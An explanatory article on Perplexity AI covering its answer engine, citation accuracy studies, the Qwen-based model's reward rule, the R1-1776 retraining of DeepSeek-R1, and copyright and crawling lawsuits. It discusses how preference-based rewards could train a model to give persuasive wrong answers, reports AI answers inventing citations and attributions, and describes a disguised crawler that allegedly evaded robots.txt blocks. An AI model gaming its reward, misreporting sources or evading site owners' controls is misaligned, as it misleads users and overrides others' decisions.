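# Perplexity AI: its answer engine, retrained models, legal disputes and approach to safety

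## The company, its answer engine and the Sonar models

Perplexity AI is a San Francisco company, started in 2022, that runs an answer engine, a service that answers questions in writing, with citations, while a search engine returns a list of links. Other companies built most of the language models that write its answers, and Perplexity trains some of them further for its own use. Since 2025 it has also offered agents, programs that carry out tasks for users. *Perplexity*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the audience for the company's search and agent tools at more than 100 million people a month.

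Two of the four founders, Aravind Srinivas and Denis Yarats, met by email after publishing nearly identical papers at Berkeley and New York University, according to Contrary Research. In July 2022 they teamed up with Johnny Ho, a former engineer at the question site Quora, and Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks. Srinivas, previously a research scientist at OpenAI, is Perplexity's chief executive, and Yarats, who came from Meta's AI laboratory, leads its technical work. Konwinski does not work at Perplexity full time, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026).

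In July 2025, Perplexity moved beyond search by launching Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant. In February 2026, it launched Perplexity Computer, an agent that divides a job among as many as 19 models at once. People use it for errands such as shopping or sending email. Agents need more computing than searches do, so Perplexity charges for them partly by use. Subscribers to the $200-a-month Max plan get 10,000 credits a month and pay for anything beyond that. The Pro plan costs $20 a month. Perplexity has given up advertising because it was concerned that ads would damage users' trust.

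### One question, from search to citation

Sacra gives "How do I provide a California employee with health insurance?" as an example of the queries that first drew people to Perplexity. In 2022 the company answered such questions by passing the top results from Microsoft's Bing to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which condensed them into a summary with citations. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, let the small startup launch without its own web crawler or search index. It also let the model write about events later than its training data. The present system has more parts, each of which can introduce a different kind of error.

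The process starts with the query, which may leave out information the search needs. The question about the California employee omits the employer's size, on which the legal duty depends, and a search based on the wrong size will return accurate pages that don't apply. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of AI search systems, cites experiments by Jang and colleagues in which rewording a query without changing its meaning affected both the decision to retrieve documents and the quality of the answer.

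Many AI systems also have to decide whether to search the web, and they can make the mistake of answering without searching when they should. Perplexity's model, Sonar, avoids this mistake because it has no mode without search. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of citations in answers about mental health, tested three models with 380 requests each through their developer interfaces (APIs). OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched for 50.3% of the requests. When it did not search, it still wrote substantive answers, averaging over 1,300 characters, with no citations. Google's gemini-3.5-flash returned search data for 88.2% of the requests, and Sonar searched for all of them.

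Because Perplexity searches every time, its answers depend more on what the search returns. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit that looked for AI-generated pages among the citations of four answer engines, found that Perplexity cites an average of 7.9 different sources per answer, against 14.7 for ChatGPT. If one of those sources is machine-written and wrong, the model can give a false answer that cites it accurately. In the mental health audit, ten web domains supplied 46.1% of Sonar's English citations and 50.2% of those in Perplexity's consumer product, so a mistake on one heavily used site can reach many readers.

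Next the system extracts passages from the pages, since feeding whole pages to a model is expensive. Perplexity tests this step by labelling parts of each document as vital, irrelevant or duplicate for a given query, according to NeuronFeed's *Perplexity upgrades Search API with better extraction and dynamic benchmarks*. A good extract keeps everything vital in as little text as possible. These aims conflict, because a short extract may keep the rule that employers must offer cover but drop the next sentence, which exempts small firms. Later steps can't recover the exemption unless the model learned it in training.

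Perplexity sends different tasks to different companies' models, and paying users can pick a model themselves. Two people can therefore ask Perplexity the same question and get answers from different models, which complicates every test of the product. Huang and colleagues, for instance, ran Perplexity's search with a Grok model from Elon Musk's xAI, and their results may not hold for Perplexity with Claude or with a model of its own. A cheap model may also misread a passage that a stronger one would understand.

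When the model then writes the answer, it tends to leave out cautious language. Huang and colleagues put 11,000 real search queries to several systems and counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the text from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini without web search, 1.5% with it, and 1.0% of the text in Google's AI Overviews. The two GPT-4o-mini figures are the better comparison because only the search changed, whereas Google's summaries come from a different model. Words expressing certainty also fell from 1.0% to 0.7% when GPT-4o-mini searched, so part of the effect may be a plainer style overall. The team reports that its test of Perplexity reinforced the main findings.

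In the last step, the answer engine attaches citations. A cited page may not exist, or it may exist but not support the sentence. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in models that search, uses a five-level scale to rate how well an existing page supports the sentence that cites it. Suppose a page states that employers with 50 or more full-time workers must offer health cover. An answer that repeats this with its condition is *supported*. "Employers must offer health cover" is *amplified*, because it drops a critical qualifier. An answer that reverses a cautious claim, or makes it unconditional, is *contradicted*. If the page only touches on the subject, the sentence is *misattributed*, and if the page backs no part of the claim, the sentence is *fabricated*. The middle levels are the hardest for a reader to catch, because the link works and the page is about the right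 subject.

### How often the citations hold up

Independent researchers have recently focused more on which pages Perplexity cites than on whether those pages support its sentences. The newest of these tests, the September 2026 audit of mental health answers, examined the choice of sources. It found that Sonar always searches, but that is not evidence that the pages Sonar cites support its answers.

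Huang and colleagues report that a 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues of four generative search engines, including Perplexity, found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements. That figure pools all four products, and Perplexity has since changed both its models and its search, so it is a poor guide to the current service. It does show that answers with many links can still contain many claims that their citations don't fully support.

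More recent figures cover deep research agents, which search many times and write long reports. The benchmark DRACO tests them on 100 tasks in ten fields. The tasks are drawn from real use of Perplexity, so the test is not fully independent of the company. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the best agent reached 65% on citation quality and 68% on factual accuracy, the agents' two weakest areas. These are the top scores among all the agents tested, not scores for Perplexity in particular. The 65% may also be too high. The same paper found that between 3% and 13% of web addresses were invented across the commercial systems it examined, and a test of whether sources support claims will overstate reliability if it assumes that every cited page exists.

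### From the "online" models to a Qwen base

Perplexity initially rented every model it used, but later began post-training existing models, known as base models, which means training them further to change how they behave. Its "online" models of 2023, so named because they answered from live search results, were the first in the line it now calls Sonar. According to Sacra, this early work used Meta's Llama 2 and a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. The 2025 Sonar was also based on Meta's Llama family. All of these base models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their parameters.

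On 22 April 2026 Perplexity (2026) announced research on a new training method, which it had applied to Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Perplexity had already adapted one Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, to make R1-1776. This time the result went into the main product. Srinivas wrote that the new model already served "a significant chunk" of daily traffic and would soon serve all default traffic. He also wrote that it both decides which tools to call and writes up the results, jobs previously split between two components. A single model can connect the two jobs, for example by searching again when the passages it has retrieved do not answer the question.

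It is unclear whether this model is a Sonar, since neither Srinivas nor the company used that name when announcing it. A model named Sonar was still available through the API in the mental health audit published that September, but the company could have replaced the model behind the name. The audit therefore does not establish whether the model was Llama or Qwen.

### The April 2026 training and its reward rule

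The training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, Perplexity trained the model on example prompts paired with the responses it wanted. This taught the model to follow instructions, stay within guardrails (limits on what it will write or do) and keep to one language. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training adjusts it towards those that score well. Perplexity does this "on-policy", meaning that the answers come from the current model rather than a stored collection. This stage aims to make searches more accurate and reduce wasted tool calls. Training a model to improve a new score can weaken behaviour it learned earlier, but Perplexity says its second stage preserves that behaviour.

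In posts collected in PulseAugur's *Perplexity details research on SFT+RL pipeline for accurate, efficient AI answers*, the company says the score combines correctness, user preference and efficiency, and that preference counts only when the answer is correct.

An example with invented scores shows the condition's effect. Someone asks when Perplexity launched Comet. One answer is polished and has eight citations but gives the wrong year, while the other is a single plain sentence with one citation and the right date. A correct answer earns 5 points, and preference is scored from 0 to 10. The example leaves out efficiency by assuming that both answers are equally efficient.

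| Answer (invented scores) | Correctness | Preference | Simple sum | Preference counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, eight citations, wrong | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Plain, one citation, right | 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

If the scores are simply added, the wrong answer gets 9 and the correct answer gets 8, so training moves the model towards the wrong one. Perplexity's rule prevents this by giving the wrong answer 0 and leaving the correct answer at 8.

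Perplexity's condition gives every wrong answer the same zero for preference, so making a wrong answer more likeable doesn't raise its score. A simpler fix would be to make correctness worth 11 points, so that no wrong answer could beat a right one. But on a hard question all of the model's attempts may be wrong, and the sum would then still give the highest score to the most likeable one. Over many such questions, the model would learn to give persuasive wrong answers.

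*Search Arena* (2026) collected more than 24,000 paired conversations in which people used two search-equipped models side by side, along with about 12,000 votes for the better one. Answers with more citations tended to win votes, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Training a model on votes like these alone would therefore reward it for adding links. With the condition in place, the model gets no reward for adding links to a wrong answer.

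As the company describes it, the condition tests whether the answer is correct, so a correct answer could receive its full preference reward even if three of its eight citations were irrelevant. The condition also depends on how correctness is judged, which the posts do not explain. If a well-written but wrong answer is judged correct, it still receives the preference reward. This risk is probably small for a launch date and larger for the question about health insurance, where a correct answer depends on several conditions.

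Perplexity claims that its Qwen models "match or beat GPT models on factuality at a lower cost". The company does not specify in the posts which GPT models it means, and the comparison is its own. Srinivas made a somewhat different claim, that the model beats GPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in cost efficiency on Perplexity's daily queries. A model can do that with slightly worse answers if they are cheap enough. The company also says that the same base model gives more accurate and better-cited answers inside Perplexity than it does "out of the box". That is plausible for a model trained for this job, but it is little evidence of how the model compares with the strongest ones Perplexity's customers could choose.

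### Funding, and buying from rivals

Perplexity's valuation rose from $150 million to about $500 million when the venture firm IVP led a round in the company's second year, as Clark and Palazzolo reported in *IVP Leads Investment in AI Search Startup Perplexity at $500 Million Valuation*. Sacra puts the valuation at $9 billion in December 2024 and $20 billion in September 2025, when the company raised $200 million. Other investors include Accel, SoftBank, Nvidia and Jeff Bezos.

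Perplexity's annualized revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was $232 million at the end of 2025. It had passed $750 million by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia In Talks To Invest In Perplexity At $30 Billion+ Valuation* (2026). In November, Srinivas said it had just passed $1 billion, according to a brief Eastmoney report, *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026).

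By then Nvidia was discussing a further investment, in a round worth billions of dollars at a valuation above $30 billion, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation*. There is no public sign that the round has closed, and on 3 November Everything-PR's *Who Owns Perplexity?* (2026) still gave $20 billion as the last confirmed value. In June, Srinivas still planned a stock market listing in 2028, according to Dina's *Perplexity keeps 2028 IPO plan as OpenAI and Anthropic file* (2026). By November he thought a 2027 listing was possible, according to Dobler's *Srinivas* (2026).

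Perplexity spends much of its revenue on models, some of them from direct competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic sell assistants and agents that do much of what Perplexity's do, and they can raise the price of a model Perplexity needs or give their own customers their best one first. In January 2026, Perplexity signed a three-year, $750 million agreement with Microsoft for access to models from both companies and others through Microsoft's cloud. Spread evenly, that is $250 million a year, more than Perplexity's annualized revenue at the time. Perplexity's Qwen-based model runs on its own platform, so default answers don't depend on these suppliers, but Perplexity still pays for a rival's model when a subscriber picks GPT or Claude.

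## How R1-1776 was made and what tests of it found

R1-1776 is a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. DeepSeek had published R1 with open weights in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. On subjects sensitive in China, it often skipped the working and either refused or gave the government's official position. Perplexity announced R1-1776 on 18 February 2025, in a post reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*.

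### How DeepSeek-R1 censored its answers

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that R1 would not answer but other models would. They drew 96 categories of sensitive subjects from material that included 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They took questions on these subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They dropped questions that any of three other models flagged as harmful, because R1 might refuse those for ordinary safety reasons. Keeping only the questions that R1 censored left 10,030 English prompts.

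R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of these cases and gave a stock reply favourable to China in the other 97.3%. When the team asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and gave no history of the movement. A reply like this is harder to notice than a refusal because readers who don't know the subject may take it for a real answer.

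The team chose the 10,030 prompts because R1 censored them, so they can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors. A further test gives a better idea. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, and R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories. The lowest rate was 67%, for questions about the Great Leap Forward.

R1 did have the information. It summarised and translated articles on the same subjects with no sign of censorship. When Naseh and colleagues got it to start reasoning before it answered, it gave full answers to 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts. This made retraining promising, since the model mainly had to be trained to use information it already had.

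### Perplexity's retraining

Perplexity's product answers questions, so a model that repeats a government's position instead is of limited use to it. eWeek describes one of the company's examples, a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 gave no financial forecast and restated China's claim to Taiwan. R1-1776 gave a financial analysis that included the risk of Chinese retaliation against Nvidia through export bans or cyberattacks.

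Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company's account of its method. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity then built a classifier, a program that sorts text, to recognise questions about these topics in several languages. It kept queries from its users that the classifier flagged with high confidence, provided the users had agreed to their use in training, and removed any that contained personal information. This left 40,000 prompts. The classifier selected prompts by topic, so R1 might have answered some of them normally.

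According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Perplexity then produced factual responses to the prompts, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the prompt-response pairs. The reasoning was probably important, because R1's censored replies, unlike its others, lacked it.

Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of its biggest challenges. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* points out that the company did not disclose where it got them. People or another language model may have written them. If a model did, R1-1776 could have learned that model's mistakes along with its willingness to answer.

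### The company's own tests

Perplexity tested R1-1776 and other models on about 1,000 prompts in several languages. Human and AI judges rated none of the replies from R1-1776 or GPT-4o as censored, compared with around 5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and about 85% of the original R1's.

Zero failures in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the model censors a share *p* of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent tries is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. This limit applies only to similar prompts and the same version of the model, and it assumes that the judges rated the replies correctly.

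Naseh and colleagues later tested R1-1776 with their 10,030 English prompts through Perplexity's API and also found no censored answers. The same calculation gives a censorship rate below about 0.03% for prompts like theirs. The two tests had similar results for R1-1776 but very different results for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek used to make R1.

| Model | Censored in Perplexity's test | Censored in the test by Naseh and colleagues |
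|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 85% | 100% (the team kept only prompts that R1 censored) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 73% | 13.4% |
| R1-1776 | 0% | 0% |

Perplexity may have used prompts that were harder for V3, or its judges may have defined censorship more broadly. Either way, the 85% figure for R1 depends heavily on how Perplexity set up its test.

Perplexity also tested whether the retraining had weakened the model's reasoning. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-1776 scored 79.8% and the original R1 scored 80.96%. The exam has 30 problems, so the gap of 1.16 percentage points is about a third of one problem. On three other benchmarks of language and mathematics, the scores differed by a few tenths of a point. R1-1776 therefore seems to reason about as well as R1, but none of these benchmarks measures accuracy on the subjects that Perplexity retrained it to discuss.

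### Refusals in Chinese

A developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, including one for an essay on censorship under China's Great Firewall. R1-1776 refused many of the requests in Chinese, according to TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B complied with most requests in English but only around half in Chinese. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less willing to answer in Chinese than in English.

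xlr8harder suspected a "generalization failure". Much of the Chinese text that models learn from has passed through censorship, so they see few examples of criticism of the government in Chinese. Experts who spoke to TechCrunch found this plausible. The test had a weakness, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the requests, and xlr8harder could not check its Chinese.

Later evidence also suggests that language affects models' answers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English. According to China Media Project's *China’s Global AI Firewall* (2025), xlr8harder's SpeechMap project added Finnish as a control in a later comparison of Chinese models, which makes it possible to separate an effect of Chinese from the effect of using any language other than English.

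### What changed in the 8-bit copy

The refusals may also have come from the particular copy of the model that xlr8harder tested. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, audited a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776, about a tenth the size of the full model. Their automated method gets a model to name subjects it avoids and then explores related subjects. A separate step checks each subject with ordinary requests and marks it as refused if the model declines at least half. The team also tried the method on a model whose refusal training is public, and it found more than 80% of the 36 subjects in that training.

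The researchers compared two copies of the 70-billion-parameter model. The full-precision copy stores each parameter in 16 bits, and the quantized copy stores each in 8. Quantization cuts the memory needed for the parameters from about 140 gigabytes to 70, which makes the model cheaper to run. The quantized copy refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic and the Chinese political system, while the full-precision copy refused none of them.

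Rounding may explain the difference, though Rager and colleagues did not test this. Suppose a parameter in the original model is 0.50 and retraining moves it to 0.52. If the quantized copy can store only multiples of 0.05, quantization rounds the new value back to 0.50, erasing the change. If this happens to enough parameters, the old behaviour could return.

The team saw similar censorship in Perplexity's public API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API had been serving the quantized copy, while the company had evaluated the full-precision one during development. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025, seven weeks after the announcement. Until then, API customers could get refusals they would not have expected from the company's published results.

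TechCrunch reported xlr8harder's results on 20 March, before the fix. If xlr8harder used Perplexity's API, quantization could explain some of the Chinese refusals, but TechCrunch does not say how xlr8harder ran the model. Quantization is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Rager and colleagues saw its effect in English as well as Chinese. Naseh and colleagues probably got their clean result after the fix, since they give 23 April as the date they consulted their web sources. They also tested only English prompts, so their result doesn't rule out a problem in Chinese.

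The two papers report conflicting results for the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek itself released. Naseh and colleagues found that it censored only 0.15% of their prompts, while Rager and colleagues found refusals across a wide range of Chinese political topics. The teams used different prompts and definitions, and they may also have started the model's replies differently. That could matter a lot, since R1's censorship mostly disappears once it begins to reason. It is therefore uncertain how much censorship there was to remove from the smaller model.

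### Whether the new answers are accurate

Some users of Hugging Face, the site where Perplexity published the weights, objected that the company had replaced one political view with another. c0rnP1ex called the model anti-China propaganda. In *R1-1776 is a model that exhibits more bias against China*, FICON-Team wrote that the model was more biased than ChatGPT and doubted that the people who collected the data had done any research in China. The strongest version of the complaint is that somebody at Perplexity had to decide which answers counted as factual. In the discussion *Thank you, Perplexity 感谢你,Perplexity*, a critic demanded the training data. A defender replied that Perplexity had left the original model available and that releasing a second one was free speech.

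Researchers can test part of this dispute by measuring the accuracy of a model's answers separately from how often it answers. Naseh and colleagues compared R1-1776's answers to 600 of their prompts with those of the original R1, which they had prompted to reason first. OpenAI's o3 judged the original more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58.2%. Because the judges only compared answers, these figures don't show how many of either model's answers were correct.

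In one example, R1-1776 described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. The answer would still pass a test for censorship because it is detailed and openly critical of the government.

The team also asked GPT-4.1 which model's answers were closer to those of o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that they treated as relatively unbiased. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1 in 69.8% of cases. This is weak evidence of political bias, because GPT-4.1 and o3-mini-high come from the same American company and an answer can differ from o3-mini-high's for many reasons. The accuracy results are more worrying for Perplexity because they suggest that R1-1776 became less reliable on the subjects it would now discuss, though they don't show that its errors favour one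 side.

Accuracy is harder to judge on disputed questions. In *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*, iliang reports asking R1-1776 in Chinese whether Taiwan is a country. The model reasoned at length and then took Beijing's position, a kind of answer that a count of refusals would miss. Another user saw nothing obviously incorrect in the answer and quoted American communiqués that acknowledge the Chinese position. But acknowledging a position is different from endorsing it, and the model went further by calling reunification a historical inevitability.

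### What the model card leaves untested

Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, covers censorship and reasoning but reports no tests of harmful requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Training a model to answer questions it used to refuse could also weaken its other refusals. In the audit by Rager and colleagues, the 8-bit copy of the smaller model still refused requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm. This is only weak evidence about the full-precision model, because quantization had brought back the copy's political refusals and may have strengthened its refusals of harmful requests as well.

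The card also gives no separate results for each language or for quantized copies. A November 2025 version of its page listed 12 downloadable quantized models. Given the problem with Perplexity's own API, anyone using one of these would need to test it for censorship again.

### Political refusals in 2026

Models from American companies also refuse some political requests. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies. It asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these, including China, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The models refused 34% of requests about these five and 14% of requests about the other five, according to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026).

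DeepSeek-R1 refused 30% of requests about the restrictive places and 4% of those about the freer ones. The report's table on Taiwan gives 0% instead of 4% for the freer places, but the gap is wide on either figure. These rates are not comparable with Perplexity's 85%, because most of the requests had nothing to do with China and the Board tested a later version of R1. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused 30% of requests about the restrictive places, but none about the freer ones. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4 both refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping and wrote all five criticising Donald Trump.

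Taiwan was an exception among the freer places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States combined. Taiwan's own laws can't explain this, since the Oversight Board chose it as a place that permits such criticism. The Board does not claim to know the cause of these differences, and it used only two prompts of this kind, both in English. R1-1776 was not among the ten models tested. Perplexity's training focused on subjects censored in China, so there is little reason to expect that it changed how the model handles requests about the Thai king or the Saudi crown prince.

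### Whether R1-1776 is still available

Perplexity appears to have stopped offering R1-1776 as a service. In July 2025, the automation company UiPath's *Release notes* still listed it among the supported models in Perplexity's API. One reseller retired it on 1 May 2026, according to BazaarLink's *R1 1776*. By November 2026, the *R1 1776* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, showed no price or provider. The same page lists many newer Perplexity models but no updated R1-1776, and there is no public sign that the company still maintains it.

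Perplexity released the model's weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and Hugging Face counted 57,030 downloads in one month in late 2025. Anyone with a copy can keep using the model whatever Perplexity does. But at full precision its 671 billion parameters take up about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so many users will need a quantized copy.

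## Disputes over crawling, copyright and access to websites

Perplexity searches the web for every answer, so its main product depends on pages that other people wrote. Since October 2024, newspapers, reference publishers, CNN, Reddit and Amazon have sued the company over how its products use their sites. No court appears to have decided yet whether its answers infringe copyright. Perplexity usually replies that its users are responsible for the disputed acts. It won an appeal against Amazon with that argument, but on grounds that may not apply to the copyright cases.

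### Fetching pages whose owners forbid it

Website owners can post a file called robots.txt to state which pages crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, may read. A crawler can ignore the file and download the pages anyway. The 2022 technical standard for these files notes that the rules do not authorise access.

The law has so far done little to enforce robots.txt. In December 2025 a New York judge, Sidney Stein, ruled that ignoring a site's robots.txt file when crawling it does not breach the American ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works. It was the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025). A publisher whose robots.txt file is ignored therefore needs another claim, usually copyright infringement.

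Wired reported in June 2024 that an undisclosed IP address, which it linked to Perplexity, had visited websites owned by Wired's parent company, Condé Nast, at least 822 times in three months. Condé Nast had blocked Perplexity's crawler in robots.txt. Srinivas replied that the address belonged to an outside supplier of crawling services. If so, Perplexity could still use what the supplier collected.

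The same month, Forbes complained of copying after Perplexity published an AI-written version of a Forbes exclusive, with little visible credit, about a drone project run by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Forbes threatened legal action. Srinivas conceded that the feature had rough edges and promised clearer attribution.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and sells them tools for blocking bots, ran a more controlled test in August 2025. It registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt to forbid all automated visitors. When its staff asked Perplexity about these domains, the answers included details of their content. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a second crawler visited, identifying itself as Chrome on a Mac and using addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Across its network,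 Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared crawler and 3 to 6 million from the disguised one. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was using "stealth, undeclared crawlers", a phrase that Reddit later used in its own suit, according to The IPKat's *It doesn't pay to make predictions* (2025). Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. If that is right, most of the 3 to 6 million daily requests were not Perplexity's, but it doesn't explain how Perplexity learned what was on the test sites.

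Perplexity also argued that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is different from crawling. Its PerplexityBot program collects pages for the search index, while a separate program, Perplexity-User, fetches them during a user's request. The company says Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt.

The distinction is reasonable when a user pastes in a link and asks for a summary, since people's browsers don't check robots.txt either. It is much weaker for questions like the one about health insurance for a California employee, where the user names no website and Perplexity's software chooses which pages to read. The owner of a chosen page also loses the user's visit, whichever program fetched the page.

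Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about particular domains, so Perplexity could fairly call those fetches user-triggered. The test on its own doesn't establish that Perplexity crawled the new sites in bulk. But a user's request doesn't justify disguising the program that makes the fetch. If the program identified itself, the site's owner could decide whether to admit it.

### Copying pages, reproducing text and inventing it

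Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the owner of the New York Post sued Perplexity in Manhattan in October 2024. They alleged a "massive amount of illegal copying", as MediaPost's *Dow Jones Faceoff* reports. They make separate claims about three acts:

- Perplexity copies their articles into its index, which it does before any user asks a question.
- Its answers reproduce their text, sometimes word for word.
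- It attributes text to their newspapers that the newspapers never published.

In one example from the complaint, Perplexity allegedly reproduced two paragraphs of a Post article about the congressman Jim Jordan and then added five that were not in it. The first two raise a copyright question, but because the added five are not copies, the publishers rely on false designation of origin, a part of trademark law that covers misleading readers about where something came from.

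The publishers have won one significant ruling, on where the case will be heard. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss it for lack of jurisdiction or move it to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025). The two sides have since fought over evidence. In March 2026 she denied the publishers documents on how Perplexity measures and optimises its product, according to Law360's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. In July she gave them access to the personal Gmail messages of two founders, Johnny Ho and Denis Yarats, who had used those accounts for company business, according to MLex's *Dow Jones, NYP Holdings win access to Perplexity AI founders' personal emails* (2026). The deadline for expert evidence was 19 October, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla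 extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026* (2026). No decision on the merits had been reported by December.

Other publishers have brought similar cases. The table gives the last step reported in each.

| Plaintiff | Court | Filed | Main allegations | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yomiuri Shimbun | Tokyo District Court | August 2025 | Copying about 120,000 articles | Suit filed |
| Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun | Tokyo District Court | August 2025 | Copying articles; false information under their names | Suit filed |
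| Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster | Southern District of New York | September 2025 | Scraping; copying into the system and in answers | Perplexity moved to dismiss the claim about answers, November 2025 |
| The New York Times | Southern District of New York | December 2025 | Copying into the index and in answers; trademark claims | The Times opposed partial dismissal, May 2026 |
| Chicago Tribune | Southern District of New York | December 2025 | Copying into the index and in answers | The Tribune opposed partial dismissal, May 2026 |
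| CNN | Southern District of New York | Mid-2026 | Copying more than 17,000 works; false attribution | Perplexity moved to dismiss much of the case, 2026 |

CNN accuses Perplexity of copying, of falsely claiming a connection with CNN, and of passing off some of its own errors as CNN's reporting, according to Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI*. A group of writers including the journalist John Carreyrou sued Perplexity and five other AI companies together in California. The judge told them to bring separate suits, Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports.

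### Who makes the copy in an answer

Most AI companies facing these suits have relied on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. Garhart (2026) points out in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* that Perplexity instead began by arguing that it did not make the copies at all.

Under American law, someone is directly liable for a copy only if they made it by a volitional act, meaning roughly that they chose to make it. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) relies on a 2008 decision about Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on its central machines. The appeals court for New York held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. Perplexity argues that its users likewise start the process and that its answer engine then runs automatically.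 It also blames the publishers for the prompts that produced their examples. In an earlier motion, it called this prompting "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026).

The comparison works best when a user asks for a detailed summary of a particular article, because the user has picked the work, much as a Cablevision customer picked a programme. When a user asks a general question, Perplexity's software picks the article, extracts passages and determines how closely to follow their wording. The Times and the Tribune replied in May that Perplexity can't blame users for the output of a system it built, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Stein's ruling that let claims about AI-generated answers proceed against OpenAI doesn't settle this argument,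 because he had not considered it.

If the user makes the copy, Perplexity could still be liable for helping the user infringe. Perplexity relies on *Cox v. Sony*, in which the Supreme Court narrowed that kind of liability in March 2026. It reads the decision as requiring that a company either encouraged infringement or tailored its service to infringement, and argues that the newspapers have plausibly alleged neither.

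Against the trademark claims, Perplexity argues that it is lawful to name a newspaper when referring to it, and that the Times has no example of Perplexity using the name to promote its own products. This defense is stronger for accurate citations than for invented ones. In the OpenAI case, Stein allowed a trademark claim to proceed over famous names attached to text that their owners did not write.

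Even if Perplexity won these motions outright, the largest copyright claim would remain, because the company did not ask the judge to dismiss the allegation that it copies articles into its index. Users do not trigger that copying, so Perplexity will need another defence.

### Fair use for retrieval and for training

That defence is likely to be fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the defendant took and the effect on the original's market. AI companies have had some success using fair use to defend training. The US government has also supported OpenAI and Microsoft in the New York Times case, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

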